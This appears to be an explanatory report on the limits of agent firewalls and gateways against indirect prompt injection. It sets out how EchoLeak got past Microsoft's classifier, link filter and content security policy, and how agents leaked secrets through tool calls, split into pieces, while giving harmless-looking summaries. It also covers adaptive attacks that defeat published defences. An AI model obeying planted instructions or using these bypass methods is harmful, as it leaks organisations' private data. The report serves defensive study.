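# Commercial firewalls and gateways for AI agents: their limits and the alternatives

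## What agent firewalls and gateways do, and what a trust boundary is

Agent firewalls and agent gateways are security products for AI agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action in other software, called a tool, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. An agent firewall inspects text entering or leaving a model or tool, and blocks, rewrites or flags anything that looks dangerous. An agent gateway is a proxy that relays traffic between an agent and its model or tools. It checks identities, applies rules and keeps logs. Many products do both jobs, and vendors use the two names loosely.

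Companies install these products because an agent with access to a mailbox or a customer database can leak or damage what is in it. The products struggle with two problems that come from the way agents run. First, attackers can plant instructions in data that the agent has to read for its work, where hostile text looks much like ordinary text. Second, the permissions an agent needs change during a long job, so a rule that suits one step can be wrong for the next.

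### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a user by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function outside the model, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends mail.

Take a support desk. A company gives its agent three tools: read_ticket returns the messages in a support ticket, read_customer returns a customer's record from the company's database, and send_email sends a message to any address. An employee asks the agent to email the customer on a certain ticket a fix for the fault. The run then goes like this:

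1. The runtime, which is the program around the model, sends the model one long text. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and descriptions of the three tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. Here it is read_ticket with the ticket's number.
3. The runtime carries out the call and appends the ticket's messages to the text.
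4. The model receives the longer text and asks for read_customer. A turn later it asks for send_email, with an address and a body.
5. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the runtime reaches its limit on turns.

The model only writes requests to use the mailbox, and the runtime executes them with whatever access the company has granted. A session is the whole series of calls and results that share one growing text. Sessions can be long. *Indirect Prompt Injection at the Tool-Response Boundary*, an unsigned practitioner's post on trackr.live, estimates that a research agent receives 8 to 40 tool results per task, but it offers no data for the estimate.

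Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold increase within the year. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server. The agent's side requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. To use a tool, it sends the name and the arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can choose and call them based on its own understanding of the conversation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call.

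### Why instructions and data run together

Anyone who can write into the ticket can add to the text that steers the agent. People other than the customer can often add to a ticket's thread, for instance by writing to the support address. In data-channel injection, also known as indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent legitimately reads. Two variants of this attack on the support desk will serve as test cases. In variant A, the planted text asks the agent to send customer records to an outsider. In variant B, the agent sends the right customer the email it was supposed to send, but the planted text has caused it to include a harmful link.

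*MATRA* (2026), a threat model of the agent OpenClaw, describes an attack that closely resembles Variant A. A malicious customer sends an email to try to get other customers' records. The analysis still rates the injection step "High" after adding a sandbox, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web program pastes a visitor's input into the text of a query, the database parses the whole string, so an attacker can write input that becomes part of the command. Parameterized queries prevent this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the value, and the database parses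 it and fixes its structure. Only then does the program supply the value, which the database can store or compare but never parses as a command.

A language model has no separate step for telling instructions from data. It receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and uses all of them to compute what is likely to come next. Developers mark the parts of the sequence, with one marker before the user's turn and another before a tool's result, but the markers are tokens too. The model learned in training how much weight to give them, and no parser enforces them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain that SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data, and that natural language has no comparable grammar. They also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues,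 who found that models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one.

Training lowers an attacker's odds of success, but repeated attempts raise them. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, in coding environments where attackers adapted their attempts: 4.7% success with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The last figure matters most when an attacker can open as many tickets as he likes.

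Better markers would not solve the problem either, because much of an agent's work requires it to let what it reads change what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is outside text that has to alter the agent's behaviour. They also describe an agent that must summarize one entry in a bug tracker, finds that the entry depends on another, and sensibly summarizes both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text that prompted the change came from and how far the task has shifted. An SQL-style placeholder would work on the support desk only if the agent merely forwarded tickets, because to write a fix it has to take in what the ticket describes.

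Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a short proof that no filter, however capable, can guarantee that it will detect an attack from the text alone. The proof compares two runs with the same request and the same document, word for word. In one run, a person with the authority to ask for the action wrote the document, and in the other an outsider did. A deterministic filter that receives only the request and the text must give the same answer both times, so it either admits an unauthorized action or refuses an authorized one. To distinguish the two runs, it would need to know who wrote the document, which the text does not show. The proof assumes the worst about the model's behaviour and rules out only a guarantee. A filter can still stop a good share of crude attacks.

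The resulting tool calls are just as ambiguous, because nothing in a call shows who wanted it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) pairs attackers' goals from published tests with innocent reasons for the same action. Deleting a file may be sabotage or routine cleanup. Forwarding a login code to an outside address may be theft, or a user helping a spouse.

David C therefore prefers to compare the language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the language model "inherently confusable" and tells organizations to plan for a risk that no product or appliance removes. He says prompt injection "may never" go away in the way SQL injection did. For now, he advises organizations to use deterministic safeguards to limit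 what the system can do, and to distrust any vendor who claims to stop the attack.

### Three places for a control

Commercial controls sit between the runtime and the model, between the runtime and the tools, or inside the runtime. A control's position largely determines what information it can use.

A proxy on model traffic receives the full text of every turn, including the standing instructions, the request, tool results, and the model's reply with any tool call it proposes. Typically a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognize attacks, scores the text, and the proxy lets it pass, removes part of it, blocks it or raises an alarm. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 17 products that screen text in this way. Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps runs at the edge of Cloudflare's network, and Akamai's Firewall for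 AI runs either at the edge or through an API. With Google Cloud Model Armor and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the developer's own code sends text to the service, so they protect only the places where that code calls them.

Several of the independent makers now belong to larger firms. According to the same directory, Lakera Guard has become Check Point AI Guardrails, CalypsoAI has become F5 AI Guardrails (F5 announced in September 2025 that it had completed the purchase), and Prompt Security belongs to SentinelOne. The news site TensorFeed reports that Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, whose gateway relays traffic to more than 1,600 models. Harvey announced in September 2026 that it was acquiring Guardrails AI. The open-source LLM Guard, once a common free choice, was archived in July 2026 and is no longer maintained.

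It matters which part of the model traffic the classifier scans. According to a post on trackr.live, most teams attach it to the user's input, where a planted ticket never appears, and scanning each tool result slows down every turn. The point about placement may hold for many installations, but no longer for all products. Agent Security Index lists tool responses among the things that Check Point's product screens, and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields can scan them for some agents in a preview version. Scanning tool results does not resolve the ambiguity, though. The same post describes an alarm for tool calls whose arguments contain text from a fetched page and not from the user. It fired constantly on requests to summarize a page and email the highlights, which made up about 60% of the first day's false alarms, by the post's guess. The support desk's honest reply could set off the same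 kind of alarm, because it also puts text the agent has fetched into a tool call.

A gateway on tool traffic sits between the runtime and the MCP servers. It receives each call with its tool name, its arguments and the caller's identity, and it receives the result on the way back. It typically applies an ordinary access rule that determines whether this caller may use this tool, perhaps with these arguments. It generally does not receive the employee's request or the rest of the conversation. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) examines one such gateway, the open-source agentgateway, which the Agentic AI Foundation hosts. Other examples are PointGuard AI's MCP Security Gateway and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, whose rules apply to one call at a time. Microsoft describes its Foundry toolbox as a single MCP endpoint that brings tools together and centralizes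 identity and governance. Fortinet's FortiAIGate covers both kinds of traffic, with guardrails on prompts and outputs as well as MCP tool calls.

The current version of the protocol, released in July, makes simple decisions easier for a gateway. It moves the tool's name into a header of the web request, where the gateway can check it without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same release removed the protocol's own session identifier, so large deployments no longer need a shared store of sessions. However, a gateway that must treat send_email differently after read_ticket now needs another way to determine that the two calls belong together.

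Gateway makers know that a correctly configured gateway can log every request and still miss a tool response that has started to carry instructions, as Obot's *Best MCP Gateways and AI Agent Security Tools (2026)* concedes. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) go further, arguing that no server or gateway can prevent injection, because MCP delivers data and instructions through one channel into one context. They conclude that only a change to the protocol could remove the cause. That seems too optimistic. A new version of MCP could carry origin labels to a checking program, which would be useful, but the model would still read data and instructions as one stream.

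A hook inside the runtime is code that runs before or after each tool call. It can have access to everything the runtime holds, including the original request, all earlier results and the exact call about to happen, and it can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI has such a check. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a tool marked read-only may run without asking the user, while one marked destructive always needs the user's approval. Whoever wrote the tool sets these marks, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, in a March 2026 post, calls them hints that clients must distrust by default. In a support desk case from *Agentao* (2026), a research runtime, the model reads the ticket and drafts the reply, but the host program's policy decides whether the agent may send it. The drawback of hooks is that each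 runtime needs its own, whereas one gateway can serve many agents.

On the support desk the three positions compare as follows.

| Position | What reaches it | Variant A: records to an outsider | Variant B: harmful link to the right customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy on model traffic | The full text of each turn and the proposed call | A classifier may flag the planted text, or the personal data in the outgoing mail | A classifier may flag the planted text; a link in a support mail looks normal |
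| Gateway on tool traffic | Tool name, arguments, caller, result | A rule on permitted recipients can stop it | Permitted tool, permitted recipient: such a rule lets it through |
| Hook in the runtime | All of this, with the request and the history | Code can compare the recipient with the address that read_customer returned | Code needs a record of where the link came from |

### Trust boundaries and reference monitors

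A trust boundary is a line that data or requests may cross only under a stated rule that a trusted mechanism enforces. The rule and the mechanism are both demanding requirements.

The reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy, has been a standard in computer security since James Anderson described it in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues restate his three requirements: the monitor must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to verify.

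A text classifier does poorly by this standard. A classifier that screens only the user's input does not run when the ticket arrives. One that does read the ticket is itself a model, so attackers can inject instructions into it too, as Narisetty and colleagues note, following guidance from the security organization OWASP. No one can verify a classifier in Anderson's sense either. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Krakauer and Schaad judge a control by whether someone can write a unit test that proves it works. They give high confidence to a check that rejects expired login tokens, which passes this test, and low confidence to cleaning a tool's output against injection, which does not. They tried the scheme on a single server, in a project they took part in, so it is more useful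 as a way of thinking than as a measurement.

A gateway with fixed rules comes much closer to being a reference monitor, but only for the calls that pass through it. In the *MATRA* analysis, the sandbox blocked network access for commands that the agent ran, but the agent's messaging tool worked outside the sandbox, so the customers' data could still leave through it. The sandbox therefore didn't meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

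Someone also has to state the rule that the monitor enforces. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the developer of an Android app knows what the app is for and declares its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent, by contrast, has only a request in ordinary language. The next request may need different permissions, while untrusted text from the previous job is still in the context. The rule must also fit the level at which the monitor works. If an agent operates a browser through clicks and keystrokes, a policy about clicks cannot express "no customer records to outsiders".

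### Biba's integrity rule

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, which dates from the 1970s like the reference monitor, is one candidate for a rule that fits every request. It protects important things from improper changes by untrustworthy sources. Data and programs carry integrity levels, which record how far they may be trusted to influence actions. In the version that matters for agents, a program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and a program may not write to anything above its level. Both rules are necessary because the drop records the contamination and the ban on writing upward keeps it from affecting anything at a higher level. Narisetty and colleagues apply this to agents by forbidding a model that has read untrusted data from authorizing a high-trust action.

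Let L be the session's level and d the level of a piece of data. Each read sets L to min(L, d), so L can fall but not rise. An action that requires level r can proceed only if L ≥ r.

The support desk needs only two levels, 1 for the employee and 0 for anything that arrives in a ticket. The session starts at L = 1 and drops to 0 after read_ticket. If send_email requires level 1, the monitor refuses the call, regardless of what the planted text says or how well it is hidden. This blocks both variant A and variant B without anyone having to recognize an attack, but it also blocks the legitimate reply, because the agent had to read the ticket to write it.

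David C recommends an informal version of the same idea, in which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. He credits it to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point to an earlier system, LOMAC, which applied Biba's rule to ordinary operating systems and ran into the same conflict between security and usefulness. Under Biba's rule, the trust level can be raised only by endorsement, in which a trusted channel vouches for the result, such as the employee reading and approving the draft. This works for a single email but becomes tiresome at five hundred a day. A finer method labels each value separately instead of lowering the whole session's level, so an address from the customer database stays trusted after the agent has read a ticket. The runtime then has to track provenance, a record of which sources and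 authors each value depends on, through everything the model does.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

A defence that refuses every request blocks every attack but does no useful work, so any test has to measure completed tasks as well as attacks. Most of the figures in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four environments (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with working tools and invented data. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Two of those goals, mailing a security code from the user's inbox to the attacker and sending a colleague a phishing link, resemble the support desk's variants.

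The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases, first version | Attack cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
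| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The figures for version 1.2.1 come from *SecOPD* (2026). All the added cases are in Workspace, whose share of the total rose from 38% to 59%. An overall score from the later version therefore depends more on office mail and calendars than a score from 2024 does, and the two are not directly comparable.

Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code scores each case by checking the simulated environment's final state, because a language model judge might be fooled by the same injection. Later reports do not always use these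 definitions. *SecOPD* counts any completed user task toward utility under attack, and notes that the same run can also count as a successful attack.

In the original tests, which used 2024 models, agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when not under attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% once the researchers added a detector. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task too.

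A low attack success rate can mislead in other ways. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that a run also records no violation if the agent never attempts an action with outside effects. AgentDojo itself has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases in which the planted text had overwritten information the user's task required, such as the contents of the bill to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task under any defence. Each rate also applies only to the attack tested. AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed message that existed before the defence under test, so it gives little idea of what an attacker who knows the defence would achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues meant others to add adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. *SecPO* (2026) still used AgentDojo version 1.2.1 in October 2026, alongside the newer benchmarks AgentDyn and DTaP.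 It ran the standard attack on every task and adaptive attacks on a selection.

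## EchoLeak: an email that got past Microsoft's injection filter

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract an organization's internal data by sending an email to one of its employees. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. The researchers named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and several other controls.

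### How the email got in and the data got out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, the system searches the organization's data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The search covers the user's mailbox and OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) by Itay Ravia of Aim's research group. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but they can add text to the data it searches by emailing the user.

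The attacker's email sat in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Aim's researchers made the email long and covered many routine workplace subjects in it, so that Copilot's search would retrieve some part of it for a wide range of questions. The retrieved text then entered the model's input alongside internal documents. The planted instructions made the model choose the most sensitive information in its input and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested that address and sent the data to the attacker's server.

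The attacker could get anything in the model's input at that moment. Ravia lists the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the organization's files, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organization. The leaked data therefore depended on what the employee had been asking about.

This attack is close to variant A on the support desk, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on the public record, that Copilot could not send email on its own. The data left when the browser displayed the answer, without a tool call, so a gateway on tool traffic would have had no call to refuse at that point.

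### Why each control failed

Microsoft's cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) classifier should have stopped the email before it reached the model. The researchers worded the email as instructions to the employee who received it, and the classifier let it through. Office mail is full of such instructions, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would probably have blocked a lot of legitimate mail too. Ravia calls detecting such an email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)" and adds that good training sets of real attacks are scarce. Other researchers have since measured how often classifiers miss attacks written to evade them.

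The second control removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It caught links written the usual way in Markdown, the formatting notation Copilot uses, but missed an alternative syntax that produces the same link. It also missed images written in the alternative syntax. This was an ordinary programming oversight and the easiest of the failures to fix.

The next defense was the browser's content security policy, which lists the domains from which the Copilot page may load images. It blocked requests sent directly to the attacker's server, but it allowed many of Microsoft's own domains, and a Teams service on one of them would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. The browser made a permitted request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the data on to the attacker. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee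 to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, while the Teams route required no action from the employee.

Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee. But this safeguard depended on the same model the attacker was steering, and the model followed an instruction in the email to leave the email out of the citations.

Each automatic check examined a single item: the text of an email, the notation of a link or the domain of a request. The attack would have failed under a rule that text from outside the organization may not determine what happens to data from inside it. To enforce that rule across these items, some component would have had to record that the instructions came from an outsider and the data from internal files, and keep both facts available until the request went out. No component in Copilot did this. Ravia called the flaw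 an "LLM scope violation", which refers to the missing rule. As he describes the attack, Copilot acted as a confused deputy.

Reddy and Gujral propose enforcing the rule at the search step. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default, use outside material only when the user asks for it, and avoid mixing the two. This would make answers worse. For example, Copilot would no longer use a supplier's emails to answer a question about a project, even if they contained the latest delivery date. An employee who wants a summary of the day's mail is also asking for outside material, so the protection then depends entirely on keeping internal documents out of that answer. Research designs such as FIDES and ROPE enforce a finer version of the rule by labeling the data.

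The case study does not measure how well these remedies work. It includes no experiments or reproduction of the attack, and it describes its comparison of defences as theoretical. The text claims that EchoLeak "fails by design" if outside emails never inform answers about internal projects, but the comparison table marks the same measure as failing against automatic data theft. The text is right, because an email that never enters the model's input cannot steer the model.

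### Microsoft's fix and the question of harm

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025. Microsoft made partial repairs in the spring and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. Public accounts describe only some of the changes. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly lets organizations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

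No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and marks it as not exploited. Ravia also writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot check this because the service runs on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

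The fix closed one route, but researchers have found others before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an emailed injection that made Copilot hide inbox data in a link in its answer. The user had to click the link for the data to leak. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed another one-click leak, which combined injection with two ordinary web flaws. Simon Willison (2025) expects the same flaw wherever a system combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* argues that only limits on sending data out can realistically be enforced. EchoLeak partly supports that view. Blocking a destination works however the attacker words the email, but Microsoft's list of permitted destinations had a gap that Microsoft had missed.

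### Copilot Studio: an alarm that did not stop the leak

In a later case, a detector apparently did recognize the attack. Companies can set up agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to start work whenever someone fills in a SharePoint form. In November 2025 the company Capsule Security found that a stranger could plant instructions in a public form's comment field. VentureBeat describes Capsule's test in *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). The agent looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it through Outlook to an address the researchers controlled, even though Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious.

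Microsoft has confirmed the flaw, but not the claim that a safety mechanism raised a flag. Its entry in the public catalogue, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw that leaks sensitive information to attackers without a login, rates it 7.5 and doesn't mention a safety mechanism. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that it knew of no exploitation. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), a copy of the advisory data, credits Capsule with the discovery. The claim about the flag therefore rests on Capsule's tests as VentureBeat reported them. Capsule sells protection for agents and announced its first funding on the day it published the flaw, so it had an interest in a striking story.

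If the account is accurate, the detector worked but the defence still failed. A flag prevents harm only if the runtime holds the agent's action until the detector has finished, then blocks the action if it was flagged. VentureBeat's article does not explain which of these conditions failed in Capsule's test. Companies often have a reason to let detectors raise alarms without blocking anything. If a support desk sends 500 emails a day and its detector wrongly flags 2% of them, staff have ten messages a day to review, whereas blocking those messages would leave ten customers without a reply.

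The leak also did not trigger Microsoft's data loss prevention, which is meant to stop sensitive data from leaving, because the agent had used a legitimate Outlook action that the system treated as authorized. VentureBeat recommends restricting such agents to addresses inside the organization. That rule would have stopped this leak even if no one had detected the attack. A support desk has to write to outsiders, so it would need a narrower rule, such as checking the recipient against the customer's recorded address.

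Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, where text in a public sales form made an agent email out customer records. Salesforce had closed an earlier leak by restricting which web addresses its agents could contact, but the new one went out by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce has patched the flaw, whereas VentureBeat, citing Capsule, reports that the email route remained open. Salesforce recommended that a person approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation is "not really an agent". Capsule instead uses small language models to judge each tool call before it runs, which lets them block an action, though they can still misjudge one.

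### Silent Egress: harmless answers, harmful tool calls

In EchoLeak, the data left through Copilot's answer, so a better check of the answer could have caught the leak. The Copilot Studio case was different because the data left through a tool call. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, February 2026) measured how often the final answer gives any sign of such a leak.

Their agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and had a tool for making web requests. In every run, the user asked it to summarize a web page. The runtime fetched the page and put its text into the model's input, next to a secret such as an access key. The page contained instructions to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. The server's log showed whether a request had arrived.

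The researchers planted the instructions in one of four places: the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and was told to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. A request reached the server in 423 of them, or 88.1%, and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. The attack succeeded in 238 of the 240 runs that sought the whole secret and in 185 of the 240 that sought it in pieces. A run counted as a success if any request arrived, so these figures do not show that the complete secret got out each time.

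In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a harmless-looking summary of the page after the agent had already sent the secret out in a tool call. A product that scans only final answers would have had nothing to find in about 400 of the 423 runs, however good its classifier. In the rest, it could have raised an alarm, but only after the request had gone out. A control can prevent the leak only if it receives the tool call before the runtime executes it.

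Even that may not be enough if the control examines each request separately. When the agent sent the secret in pieces, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognizable sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The paper gives a matching figure of 15.8% for the first three requests, which is impossible under its own definition because those three include the first. A drop is plausible, but the exact numbers may be unreliable.

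The team then tested each defence 30 times against the version of the attack that put its instructions in the page's body and sent the secret whole.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
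| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The result is clearest for the list of permitted domains, where the agent fell for the attack every time but the data never left. The zeros for the two filters at the bottom are weak evidence that those filters work. Both filters examine a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings while such a filter is active, but they do not explain how the model could detect it.

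The 88.1% is weak evidence of how stronger models would fare. The set-up favoured the attacker, with the secret in plain view and almost no standing instructions. Single attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded far less often in Anthropic's tests. The researchers argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they did not test any. The finding about harmless answers probably applies better to stronger models, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has good reason to let the agent finish the user's task.

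The perfect score for permitted domains also depended on an easy test case, in which the attacker's server was not on the list. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can get around such a list by using trusted sites that they have compromised or that redirect visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak sent data out this way, through a Teams service on Microsoft's own list.

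## Filters and sanitizers tested by attackers who adapt

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, but a company cannot estimate from one bypass how often its own filter would fail. A catch rate measured on known attacks is not enough either, because a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets through. In 2025 two research teams tested filters against attackers who do this, and the filters did much worse than they had against known attacks.

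### How classifiers and sanitizers work

Developers usually build an injection classifier by fine-tuning a small language model such as BERT on a mixture of harmless text and known injections. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the product withholds any text that scores above it or replaces the text with a stock refusal.

Lowering a classifier's detection threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text. Because attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 tool results a day and ten of them contain injections. A classifier that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results raises about 109 alarms, of which nine are real.

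A sanitizer rewrites text instead of scoring it. It is usually a general-purpose language model that copies a tool's result, leaving out anything that looks like an injection, and the agent reads only the copy. If a support ticket contains one planted sentence, the agent can still get the customer's description of the fault, whereas a classifier that scores the whole ticket has to withhold all of it or none. But the sanitizer has to read the hostile text to clean it, so an attacker can try to steer the sanitizer too.

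### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack, such as AgentDojo's standard message, stays fixed, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to success, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran this loop in four ways:

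- The gradient attack uses the model's internal values to calculate which tokens to swap. It needs full access to the model, and the team considers it unreliable for text.
- The reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write injections, rewarding it for texts that come closer to success.
- The search attack keeps a pool of texts. One language model rewrites the promising ones and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The attacker gets up to 800 queries to the defended agent in each case.
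- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and then revise their text.

The team assumed a strong attacker, with ample computing power and knowledge of the system's design, because it wanted to find out whether each defence works at all, however much effort it takes to break. Security researchers commonly make this assumption. An attacker in the field may get far less feedback, so the results are better evidence of whether the designs work than of how often companies will suffer a breach.

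### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Threat tested | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers set trusted text apart from the rest | Injection | Above 95% |
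| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injection | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized standing instruction | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI detector | Classifier | Injection | 90% |
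| PromptGuard | Classifier | Injection | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Injection | 71% |
| Google Model Armor | Proprietary filter | Injection | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Injection | 95% |

Ten of these tests concerned injection. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules, so their results matter less for a company worried about planted tickets. The tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel involved no tools, and the attacker only had to change the model's answer. The other eight injection tests used agents with tools, in 80 attack cases from AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Workspace environments. Because the benchmarks and models differ, the percentages can't be used to rank the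 defences.

AgentDojo's static attack had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the search attack reached 96% in the same kind of environment. Training on known attacks had taught the model to resist those attacks but few others.

The team tested MELON against attackers who knew its design and attackers who didn't. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarize the tool results in place of the user's request. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the tool result and raises an alarm. An attacker who didn't know this design still succeeded in 76% of cases, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model. An attacker who knew it found injections that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded in 95% of cases.

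### What the filters stopped and what they cost

The four filters are the closest to what agent firewalls do. One of them, Model Armor, is the only proprietary service in the study. The figures below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last column.

| Filter | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
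| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |

Nasr and colleagues left some injection tasks out of the Protect AI tests because the detector had removed the secret that the attacker wanted, mistaking it for an attack. The attack rates for Protect AI are therefore not strictly comparable with the others.

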